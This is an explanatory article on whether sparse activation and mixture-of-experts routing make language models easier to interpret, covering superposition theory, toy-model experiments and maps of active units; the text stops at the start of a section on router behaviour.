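# Does input-dependent sparse activation make neural networks easier to interpret?

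## What sparse activation is, and four claims about reading it

A neural network has input-dependent sparse activation when only a small share of its units is active on any one input, and the input determines which. The most common case in language models is the mixture of experts (MoE), in which a layer consists of many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes MoE as the dominant choice for scaling up large language models.

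Engineers build networks this way to save computation. Sparse activation also matters for interpretability, the study of what the insides of a trained network compute. A network is hard to analyze when every part contributes to every answer. If only a tenth of it contributes to each answer, and running the network already shows which tenth, the network seems easier to understand. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, partly because "easier to interpret" covers several different claims.

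### The feed-forward layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Herbst and colleagues, one step is

r(next) = r + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Because the components' outputs are added together, a component can affect the final prediction only through the vector it adds.

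A standard feed-forward layer does its work in two multiplications with a simple function between them. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, write it as

FFN(x) = V · σ(Kᵀx)

Each neuron has one column of K and one column of V. The neuron multiplies the input x by its column of K to measure how well the input matches a stored pattern, and the function σ turns that match into an activation. The layer then scales the neuron's column of V by the activation and adds the result to its output, so a neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing.

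Whether zeros occur depends on σ. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns all others into exact zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that about 93% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model with a squared ReLU. In a smaller model, the share rose during training from about half to 82%, though nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros.

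However, a high share of zeros doesn't prove that the input determines which neurons are active. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports 94.8% zeros in a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model, but a large fraction of that model's neurons had input weights close to zero. Those neurons are dead, meaning they are off for every input, so their zeros carry no information about the input.

Most current language models don't use ReLU. They use smoother functions such as SiLU and GELU inside gated layers, where one projection of the input multiplies another. These layers produce many values near zero but almost none at exactly zero. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter comparison, the SiLU version had practically no exact zeros. Researchers therefore have to decide which values count as active. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues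 (2025) kept only the largest entries, zeroed the rest, and looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model still kept 99% of its performance. This rule is sensible, but the resulting active set still depends partly on the investigator's choice.

Top-k activation removes the ambiguity by keeping a layer's k largest values and setting the others to zero. You et al. trained a model with an approximate version of this rule, so that only 8% of feed-forward neurons are active per token. Its benchmark results stayed close to those of Gemma-2, the ordinary model whose training recipe they followed.

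### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer switches whole blocks of neurons on and off. It replaces the single feed-forward network with E smaller or equal-sized ones, the experts, and adds a router, usually a single linear map, that scores them. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the standard form. For a token with vector x, the router computes one score per expert:

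s = Wx + b

The layer then takes the set S of the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), with j running over S

The output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute, writing fᵢ(x) for the output of expert i:

y = Σ gᵢ fᵢ(x), with i running over S

If a layer has four experts, k = 2, and the router's scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1, then the first two experts go into S and the other two don't run for that token. The weights of the first two are e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27, so the layer adds 0.73 f₁(x) + 0.27 f₂(x) to the residual stream.

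Some models take the softmax over all the experts before selecting any, and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses this order in its equations. The same two experts are still selected, but their weights are about 0.64 and 0.24. Anyone comparing router weights between models needs to know which order each model uses.

An expert with a large weight can also contribute little. If f₁(x) is close to the zero vector, the expert with weight 0.73 adds almost nothing for this token. Herbst and colleagues raise this as a practical problem. Selection gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, but one has to look at the vector it added to find out whether it did much.

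The ratio k/E is the routing sparsity, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing. The four open models that Yoon and colleagues studied give an idea of the range:

| Model | Parameters, total / active per token | Layers | Experts per layer (E) | Selected (k) | k/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion / 3.3 billion | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion / 3.6 billion | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0.13 |
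| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion / 2.4 billion | 27 | 64, plus 2 always on | 6 | 0.09 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion / 1.3 billion | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0.13 |

Researchers build such models to add parameters without a matching increase in computation. A network with more parameters can absorb more information, but an ordinary dense network uses all of its parameters on every token, so its computation grows with them. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) trained language models with different total numbers of experts but only four active at a time, which kept the computation per word about the same. The model with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) 24% lower than baselines with the same computation.

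Without correction, though, the router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts chosen more often get more training, improve, and are then chosen even more. Developers counter this by adding a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula as E · Σ DᵢPᵢ, where E is the number of experts, Dᵢ is the share of a batch's tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 if use is perfectly even and 4 if one expert takes everything.

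Load balancing sends tokens to different experts for reasons unrelated to their meaning, which matters to anyone trying to interpret the router. Lasy and colleagues argue that when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the load-balancing penalty forces tokens from one subject to spread over many experts, which works against having one expert for medicine, another for law, and so on.

### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

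Researchers usually describe what a unit means in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In this model, when several features are present, the network adds their directions together, each scaled by the feature's strength. The paper acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

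In language models, it seems rare for a feature to have a neuron to itself. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. If each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so interference causes few problems.

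A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap after training. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder maps an activation vector x to a longer vector z in which only a few entries are non-zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from those few:

z = TopK(A(x − b) + a), x̂ = Bz + b

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. The columns of B then form a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each column stands for a single feature. They disagree about how well this works, and training one SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute. An SAE adds input-dependent sparse activation to a model from outside, so a model that is already sparse is appealing partly because it might not need one.

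Each unit, whether a neuron, an expert or an SAE entry, needs a description, but large models have too many units for people to describe by hand. The automated interpretability score uses language models instead. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which the unit was highly active and writes a short description, such as "closing brackets in LaTeX". Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the unit. The score is some measure of how often the scorer is right. A high score means that the description predicts when the unit is active, but the score doesn't measure how the unit then affects the output.

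### Four claims

People who call sparse networks more interpretable may mean any of the following:

- Single units have cleaner meanings: a neuron or expert responds to one concept where its counterpart in a dense network would respond to many.
- The pattern can be read: from the list of active units, an observer can tell what kind of input the network is processing.
- The pattern explains the decision: the list of active units accounts for why the model gave this output and not another.
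- Inspection becomes cheaper: understanding the network to a given standard takes less labour or computation.

It is tempting to treat these as steps on one staircase, but they come apart easily.

A pattern of active neurons can be unreadable even if every neuron has one perfectly clear meaning. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and 8% are active, there are 800 meanings to read per token, and 24,000 over thirty such layers. Nobody can take in a list that long. A pattern can also be readable when its units are polysemantic. Suppose a router selects two of three experts, where A handles chess and cooking, B handles chess and law, and C handles cooking and law. Each expert covers two subjects, but the selected pair identifies the subject without error: A and B mean chess, A and C mean cooking, and B and C mean law.

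A pattern of active units can be easy to read and still not explain a decision. Suppose a toy network for loan applications has two ReLU neurons, one computing max(0, income − debt) and the other max(0, debt − income), and approves the loan when the first exceeds 2. For an applicant with income 5 and debt 1, the first neuron outputs 4 and the network approves the loan. For an applicant with income 3 and debt 2, the same neuron outputs 1 and the network denies the loan. In both cases only the first neuron is active, and its meaning is plain ("income exceeds debt"), but the decision depends on how strongly it fires, which the list of active units leaves out.

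In a ReLU network, the pattern of active units and the weights together determine exactly what the network computes for a given input. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, prove that once the set of active units is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear map from input to output. So for any given image, we can write down the exact formula the network applied, pixel by pixel. They did this for VGG16, an image classifier, but the formula wasn't an explanation a person could use. They concluded that the resulting pictures gave no good view of what was going on inside the network, because the evidence in an image lies in groups of pixels and the formula weighs pixels one at a time.

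Mixture-of-experts models also have a gap between reading the route, meaning which experts the router selects, and explaining the output. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) looks for an expert's role in the layer's output rather than in the tokens that reach the expert, because the router selects the token while the information the expert adds is in the output. Yoon and colleagues tested how much the route matters by replacing it. At the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the model worked through hard mathematics problems, they swapped the eight selected experts for other sets of eight and recorded the probability of the token that had actually come next. On 79% of tokens, the swap changed almost nothing. The original route gave that token an average probability of 99.6%, and the best route they tried gave 99.8%. Even an accurate label for the original route can hardly explain a prediction that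 many other routes would also have produced. The alternatives were drawn from the 32 experts the router ranked highest for the token and could share experts with the original, so the result doesn't show that any eight experts would do. The route also mattered considerably on the 7% of tokens where the prediction was least certain, with a probability of 40% for the original route and 61% for the best alternative.

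Finally, even if the active set explained every decision, inspecting the model might still take an enormous amount of work. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 experts to describe. If an expert's meaning depends on which other experts are active, as in the chess and cooking example, then an investigator has to describe sets of experts, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from the 128 in each layer. Sparse activation can also reduce the work without explaining a decision, because an investigator who studies one token can skip the 120 experts per layer that didn't run, whatever the other eight mean.

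### The early argument

The intuitive case for optimism predates most of the measurements. Elhage and colleagues based it on why superposition arises. Most neurons are useful only in special circumstances. For example, a neuron for German is not useful on French text. A dense network computes that neuron anyway, which creates pressure to use it for other features too. A mixture-of-experts model can leave it switched off and save the computation, which reduces the pressure. In the ideal case, a model would spend computation only on active neurons. One neuron that serves three rare features and fires on 3% of inputs would then use the same amount of computation as three dedicated neurons that fire on 1% each, and sharing would gain nothing while adding interference. Elhage and colleagues called this ideal probably too optimistic, since real models must switch neurons off in whole blocks, but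 they expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition.

In the early 2020s, alignment researchers debated this question on an online forum. The opening post argued that if the difficulty of understanding a system grows at least with the square of its size, then five systems of n/5 units are together at least five times easier to understand than one system of n units. It also argued that the router would force experts to specialise, so an investigator would start with a good guess about what a block of neurons was for.

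The replies were mostly sceptical. One pointed out that the models of the day had perhaps 10 to 100 experts, each with hundreds or thousands of neurons. It argued that since nobody could yet interpret GPT-2 small, a language model of about 124 million parameters, cutting GPT-3 into a hundred pieces would only produce a hundred networks that nobody could interpret. Another critic objected to the idea of forced specialisation, because training only lowers the loss function, which contains no term for divisions that make sense to people. This critic added that the argument for forced specialisation would also predict that attention heads, which split a layer into parallel parts too, make transformers easy to read, but years of work on attention heads had shown little sign of this.

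The first sceptic conceded that for some tasks, a high-level view of which expert is active, and when, might be enough to get a sense of what is going on. This concession is about whether activation patterns are readable, while the sceptic's objection was about how much work it takes to understand what happens inside the experts. Much of the exchange drifts between these two issues.

The objection about size has since become somewhat weaker. Even if all 30.5 billion parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B were divided among its 6,144 experts, each would have fewer than five million, a small fraction of the number in GPT-2 small. But as experts have become smaller, their number has grown, and a network of five million parameters can still hold features in superposition. The comparison with attention heads doesn't depend on size. Answering it requires evidence that routing changes the units inside an expert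 in a way that merely splitting a layer into parallel parts does not.

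## What theory and toy models predict

In a trained language model, it is hard to check whether routing changes the units inside an expert, because nobody has a list of the features the model should contain. A toy model avoids this problem because the researcher invents the features, generates data from them, and trains a network small enough that its weights show where each feature is represented.

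### Squeezing features through too few dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes n features and compresses them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means that features are rare. A matrix W compresses the input, and its transpose tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

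Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the squared error on feature i. Column Wᵢ of W is the direction assigned to feature i. Its length is about one if the network represents the feature and about zero if it does not.

Two features and one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. With W = [1, 0], the network stores only the first feature. With W = [1, −1], it stores both as opposite directions on one line. If only one feature is present, h is 1 for the first or −1 for the second, and the ReLU removes the negative value from the absent feature's output, so recovery is perfect. If both are present, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for each.

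Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the average error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Ignoring the second feature gives an average error of p. Sharing the dimension gives 2p², because both features come out wrong whenever both are on. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.05 if the second feature is ignored and 0.005 if the dimension is shared. Sharing gives the lower error for any p below one half.

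Extending this arithmetic slightly shows why the change between strategies is abrupt. Suppose that errors on the second feature count r times as much as errors on the first, with r below 1. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of rp and sharing gives a loss of (1 + r)p², so sharing is better when p is below r/(1 + r). For r = 0.1, the boundary is at about p = 0.09. As p falls past the boundary, the network with the lower loss switches from ignoring the second feature entirely to giving it a full-length direction. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries of this kind, which they call phase changes. Their map also has a region where the second feature is so important that it gets the dimension to itself.

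To measure how much room a feature gets, they define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features lie along its direction. For the pair W = [1, −1], the first feature has numerator 1² = 1 and denominator (1 × 1)² + (1 × −1)² = 2, so D = 1/2. The second also gets 1/2, and the two halves add up to the one dimension available. A represented feature at right angles to all others gets 1, and an ignored feature gets 0. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane get 2/3 each. The total can never exceed m.

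Dimensionality measures how much features overlap, not whether each neuron has a clear meaning, so a network without superposition can still have neurons that are hard to interpret. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features are at right angles and each aligns with one neuron. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, so both neurons become polysemantic, but the features still don't overlap and each still has a dimensionality of 1. Shi and colleagues also describe toy models by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random initialisation produced polysemantic neurons even though there were enough dimensions for every feature.

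Experiments with invented features can't show whether the theory holds for text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested it with features that a small language model had learned from children's stories. They took a feed-forward layer with 8,192 neurons, only 8 of them active per token, and trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its output. To link neurons across the two layers, they averaged the activity of the dense neurons over the tokens on which each original neuron fired, and then did the same in reverse. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to one original neuron, and about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to one dense neuron. For example, one dense neuron combined original neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

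The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing, because several original neurons fire on the same token and the average includes unrelated ones. The weights still support the main finding. A dense neuron's weight vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its original neurons' vectors, against 0.15 for a shuffled comparison. Compressing a wide, sparse layer into a narrow, dense one seems to produce polysemantic neurons, but these results don't show whether routing reverses the process.

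### Adding a router

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds routing to the toy model. Each of the E experts has its own bias and its own matrix Wᵉ, with m dimensions. A linear router picks k experts and renormalises their routing weights, as in a standard MoE layer. Each selected expert reconstructs the whole input.

Their first comparison used 20 features of decreasing importance, each present 10% of the time. A dense network with six dimensions represented 10 of the features. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) network with three two-dimensional experts, one selected per input, represented 8. In the dense network any feature could interfere with any other, while in the MoE features interfered only within the same expert. This separation follows from the design, since only one expert runs on each input and features stored in different experts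 never share a vector, so training determines only how many features share each expert's two dimensions.

The main comparison measured this crowding, with 100 equally important features and networks of equal total size:

| Network | Dimensions per expert (m) | Selected (k) | k/E | Dimensions in use per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 |
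| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |

The networks are equal in total size only if you count just the matrices W, which hold 2,000 numbers in every network. The router of the 20-expert network adds another 2,000. The routing sparsity k/E also hardly varies, so this experiment tests the effect of dividing a network into more and smaller experts, not the paper's main claim that sparser routing reduces superposition.

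Chaudhari and colleagues measured the number of features per dimension. In a dense network this is ‖W‖²/m, since the squared lengths of the columns add up to roughly the number of represented features. For an MoE they used

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where pₑ measures how much the network uses expert e. A value above 1 means superposition. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the value fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 to 20. The MoEs tended to stay near one feature per dimension.

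The decline from 4 to 20 experts could come partly from the formula for features per dimension. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the network uses expert e and as the expert's average renormalised weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. The renormalised weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by k shrinks the result by a factor of 2 for the 10-expert network and 5 for the 20-expert one. With these weights, if every expert held two features per dimension, the formula would give 2, 1 and 0.4 for the MoEs with 4, 10 and 20 experts. The gap between the dense network and the 4-expert network doesn't have this problem, because k is 1 there.

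The narrowness of the experts could also explain that gap. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained dense toy models with 10,000 features and varied the width. The number of features per dimension peaked around the width at which the network could represent every feature, so narrower dense networks packed fewer features into each dimension even without routing. That critical width grows roughly as A · log(n/A), where A is the average number of features present at once. Routing doesn't reduce A when features are independent, because the router sends the whole input to each selected expert. An expert with five dimensions therefore receives as many simultaneous features as the dense network with twenty, and it probably fails to represent many of them. The comparison doesn't include a dense network of width five, which would have separated the effect of routing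 from the effect of narrowness.

The reconstruction losses fit this reading. The dense network had a lower loss than every MoE at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which lets the dense network represent more features in total. So the MoEs' representations were cleaner at least partly because they left features out. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest in their abstract that routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but this comparison doesn't support that. It also isn't a fair test of how much performance routing sacrifices, since the MoEs used only four or five dimensions per input, while the dense network used twenty.

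### Gradual transitions

In another set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues made each expert as wide as the dense network, selected one expert per input, and used only two or three features. Routing sparsity did vary here, because the number of experts ranged from one to the number of features. They mapped how each expert treated the last feature as its importance and the overall sparsity changed, training ten networks per point and keeping the best. The dense networks showed the sharp boundaries that Elhage and colleagues had found. With two or three experts, the boundaries mostly gave way to gradual transitions, and some experts had much less superposition than the dense network. Average loss also fell as experts were added, as expected, since each new expert adds dimensions.

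A likely reason for the smoother picture is that each expert trains only on the inputs that the router sends to it, and the router changes during training. An expert that receives most of the inputs containing one feature has a different trade-off from other experts, even with the same overall sparsity. Some of the smoothness may also be noise. Between sparsities of about 0.48 and 0.7, several of the MoE maps show a patchwork of ignored, overlapping and separate features, which Chaudhari and colleagues interpret as a sign that the different strategies have similar losses.

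Gradual change also occurs without routing. In the large dense models of Guo and colleagues, the share of represented features rises continuously with width until it reaches 100%, even though at small widths each feature is either well represented or almost absent. A network can change smoothly as a whole while its features switch one by one, so a smooth transition is weak evidence that an architecture represents features in a new way.

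### From toy experts to language models

Chaudhari and colleagues explicitly define an expert as "more monosemantic" when its features overlap less, which is easy to misread as a claim about neurons. Their experts have no activation function between compression and reconstruction, so rotating all the feature directions in an expert leaves its output unchanged, and nothing pushes a feature to line up with a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues studied a toy model with a ReLU in the hidden layer, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but all became highly polysemantic when each feature was present only 0.1% of the time. Adding a router to that model would come closer to testing whether routing helps neurons represent single features.

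Routing is also easier in the toy model than in a language model. The toy router receives the original list of features before any compression, while a language model's router receives the residual stream, where features may already overlap. Separate blocks can prevent interference inside the experts, but features from different experts can still interfere once they are back in the residual stream.

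Treating features as independent is a further simplification, because features in text come in groups. Elhage and colleagues trained a dense network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where the features in a group always appeared together. The network placed the features within each group at nearly right angles and let the two groups overlap, which did the least harm. If a router instead sent each group to its own expert with five dimensions, the total number of dimensions would be the same, but ten features that always appear together would have to share five of them. Lasy and colleagues argue on similar grounds that it helps to route unrelated topics to the same expert. If they are right, the pressure to avoid interference could keep features apart inside an expert but make the expert as a whole harder to label.

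Some evidence comes from language models, but it is hard to interpret. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer MoE and a dense model with equal active parameters on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes both models with a single set of features, on the output of the third layer. This gave 910 features specific to the MoE, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 classed as shared. The smaller number for the MoE agrees with the toy result. But the MoE's own features were active more often than the shared ones, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that they are more specialised, and the study didn't examine what any of the features meant. Herbst and colleagues infer from probes of larger trained models that sparse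 routing reduces superposition.

These measurements all concern the features a model stores, not what an observer can learn from seeing which expert the router selected. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an ideal MoE for inputs with at most *a* features present at once. It has one expert for every possible set of *a* features, each with enough dimensions to keep its features apart, and the router picks the expert that matches the input. In theory, this network has no superposition, and an observer can also tell from the selected expert which features to look for. But with 100 features and five present at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

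The trained toy networks were much less readable. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks on 100 features. Each network had ten experts of ten dimensions and selected one expert per input. After ordinary random initialisation, 46% of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and 39% had exactly one. For experts with one such feature, the router selected the expert on 9.6% of all inputs and on 17.9% of inputs containing the feature. By Bayes' rule, the feature is therefore only about 1.9 times as likely to be present when its expert is selected as it is across all inputs. If a feature is present in 10% of all inputs, it would be present in about 19% of the inputs for which its expert is selected.

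When the researchers initialised the router's weights so that each expert began with its own group of features, the share of experts without a clean feature fell to 34%, and the 17.9% figure rose to 23.9%. In smaller networks, the features that experts kept clean were the important ones they had started with. When all features were equally important, every expert kept all of its features in superposition.

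The router's choice of expert was far more informative when an expert's clean feature was the only feature in the input. The router then chose that expert 67% of the time after random initialisation and every time after the assigned initialisation, but tokens in real text seldom carry only one feature.

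## Maps of which units are active

Trained models, unlike toy models, do not come with a known list of features, so researchers start from the activations. They record which units are active for each of many inputs, group inputs with similar patterns, and check whether the groups match a recognisable category, such as a topic or a language.

### From a list of active units to a map

The raw record is a list of active units for each token and layer. GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so one token gives 24 lists of four experts. These lists can be written as a vector of 768 entries, with ones for the 96 selected experts and zeros for the rest.

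A text has many tokens, so researchers usually average over them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, define a text's frequency vector at one layer as

p = (1/Tk) Σ mₜ, with t running over the T tokens

where mₜ is the vector of zeros and ones for token t. Each entry of p is the share of all selections that went to one expert, and the entries add up to one. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) averages the router's probabilities instead, which also gives some credit to experts that narrowly missed selection.

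Jaccard similarity compares two records by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one. Suppose the router picks experts 2, 7, 11 and 30 for one token and 2, 7, 19 and 25 for another. The two sets share two experts and contain six different experts in total, so their similarity is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, even though half of each token's experts are the same.

A similarity of 0.33 is high for sets of four experts out of 32, because two random sets of that size have an average similarity of about 0.07. But chance similarity rises quickly with the size of the sets. If each set contains a fraction f of all experts, random sets have a similarity of roughly f/(2 − f), which is 0.33 when each set holds half of the experts and 0.67 when it holds 80% of them.

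Jaccard similarity also ignores how often a text uses each expert. If 90% of one text's selections go to expert A and 10% to expert B, and another text has the reverse split, their Jaccard similarity is 1 because both use the same two experts. Cosine similarity multiplies the two frequency vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths, which here gives 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.22. Studies of language often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. It is 0 when two texts use the experts in the same proportions and 1 bit when they have no expert in common.

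Once every pair of inputs has a similarity score, a researcher can look for groups. The k-means method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To draw a picture, researchers use t-SNE or UMAP, which turn each long vector into a point on a plane and are designed to keep similar inputs close together. The axes have no meaning, and the distance between two far-apart clumps does not reliably measure how different they are.

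Clumps can also come from the way the vectors were built. *SciDFM* (2024) describes a map for a science language model, made from 100 research papers in each of four fields, 100 chemical molecules and 100 amino acid sequences. The method adds up the router's scores over all tokens in each text, applies a softmax, joins the results from all layers, and uses t-SNE to reduce them to three dimensions. Because the scores are summed rather than averaged, a consistent difference between experts grows with the length of the text. If expert A outscores expert B by 0.01 per token, A has about 2.7 times B's weight after 100 tokens and about 22,000 times after 1,000. A molecule is far shorter than a research paper, so the two could land in separate clumps even if the router gave their tokens the same scores on average.

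Comparing the result with random sets of experts wouldn't reveal this problem, so a researcher also needs texts of similar length. A router may also favour some experts on all inputs, so comparing the similarity between topics with the similarity among texts on one topic is more informative.

### Maps of dense networks

Maps of active units are older than today's mixture-of-experts language models. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built *ACTIVIS* with engineers at Facebook who wanted to inspect both single inputs and groups of inputs. It displays a grid with a row for each input or group and a column for each neuron. Darker circles mean stronger activation, and a group's row shows average activations. A t-SNE plot next to the grid shows which inputs activate the neurons similarly.

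The paper's main example is a classifier that sorts questions into six types. An imagined user notices that the model mistakes many questions about numbers for requests for a description, and that many of these begin with "What is". She adds a row to the grid for all questions with that opening and sees no pattern in it, which suggests that the model hasn't learned to tell the different kinds apart. The grid supports a guess she had already formed by reading the questions.

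In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) replaced raw activations with a record of the strongest units. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Its units are channels, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. For each image and layer, they took each channel's highest activation, scaled these values to add up to one, and recorded the channels with the largest values until they accounted for 3% of the total. They then counted how often each channel was recorded for each class. The counts for each class formed a vector, and they compared these vectors by cosine similarity and mapped them with UMAP.

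They also linked the channels in each layer to the channels in the previous layer that contributed most to them. The resulting graph for the tench, a fish, included a channel that responds to hands holding a fish. The classifier recognises tench accurately, but apparently does so partly by detecting the hands of people holding them.

But a strongly active channel doesn't necessarily affect the output, so other researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons that still produces the network's original output for an image, and treated this set as the critical pathway. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that this procedure can select neurons that were off when the network processed the image. Removing a neuron changes the input to later neurons, which can switch some of them on. Suppose neuron A outputs 1, neuron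 B computes max(0, 1 − A), and the network outputs A + B. Then B is off and the output is 1. If A is removed, B outputs 1 and the network's output is still 1. The search could therefore keep only B, although A produced the original output.

To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately never removes a neuron while it is off. They ran it on VGG-16 and kept 10% of the neurons for each image. About 69% of the neurons it kept had originally been off. This is an extreme case that the criterion allows. For an existing pruning method with its usual starting values, the figure was about 8%.

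They instead ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to the output, a method that never selects an inactive neuron. They then restricted the network to the neurons selected for a photograph of figs and generated an image that maximised its output. The pathway chosen by contribution produced figs, while most of the pathways chosen by pruning produced something like noise. So a sparse set of units can reproduce the network's answer without being the set that the network used.

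In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) turned the activity of dense networks into short codes. They ran training images through a trained network, used k-means to cluster the activations of several layers separately, and described each new image by its nearest cluster in each layer. The code 2 → 5 → 1 means cluster 2 in the first chosen layer, cluster 5 in the next and cluster 1 in the last. The clusters come from this analysis, and the network itself doesn't switch between them.

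One test of the method used a network with a known flaw. In 90% of its training images, cats came with a red patch and dogs with a blue one. The network classified 96.5% of images correctly when the patches followed this rule and 54% when the colours were random, so it had mostly learned the patches. Three cluster paths covered nearly all of 10,000 images. One had 4,578 images, all but two with blue patches, and another had 4,572 images, all but five with red patches. The third had 847 images with mixed colours and about as many cats as dogs. The paths mainly reflected the patch colours the network relied on, even though a person would say the pictures were of cats and dogs.

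In another test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second, simpler model to predict, from the path alone, which of five hair colours a classifier would choose. It was right 81% of the time with five clusters in the final layer and about 90% with fifteen. Some of this agreement is close to circular, because the final layer holds the scores for the five colours, and finer clusters of those scores come closer to restating the answer. With the earlier layers alone, the model was right 78% of the time. That result is more informative, but judging it would require knowing how often always guessing the most common colour would be right.

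The same answer can also come from different paths. Shifting the images by up to 5% of their width and height changed about a fifth of the cluster assignments, while accuracy stayed at 91%. The number of paths also grows quickly with the size of the network. In a vision transformer trained on 1,000 classes, clustering four layers gave 800,000 possible paths, of which 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, so labelling them would leave more than half of the images without a description.

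### What routers respond to in language models

A mixture-of-experts model already assigns each token to specific experts, so researchers don't have to choose a number of clusters. Most maps compare the use of experts layer by layer, though researchers sometimes group tokens by their whole path through the experts or use SAEs to describe what a router responds to.

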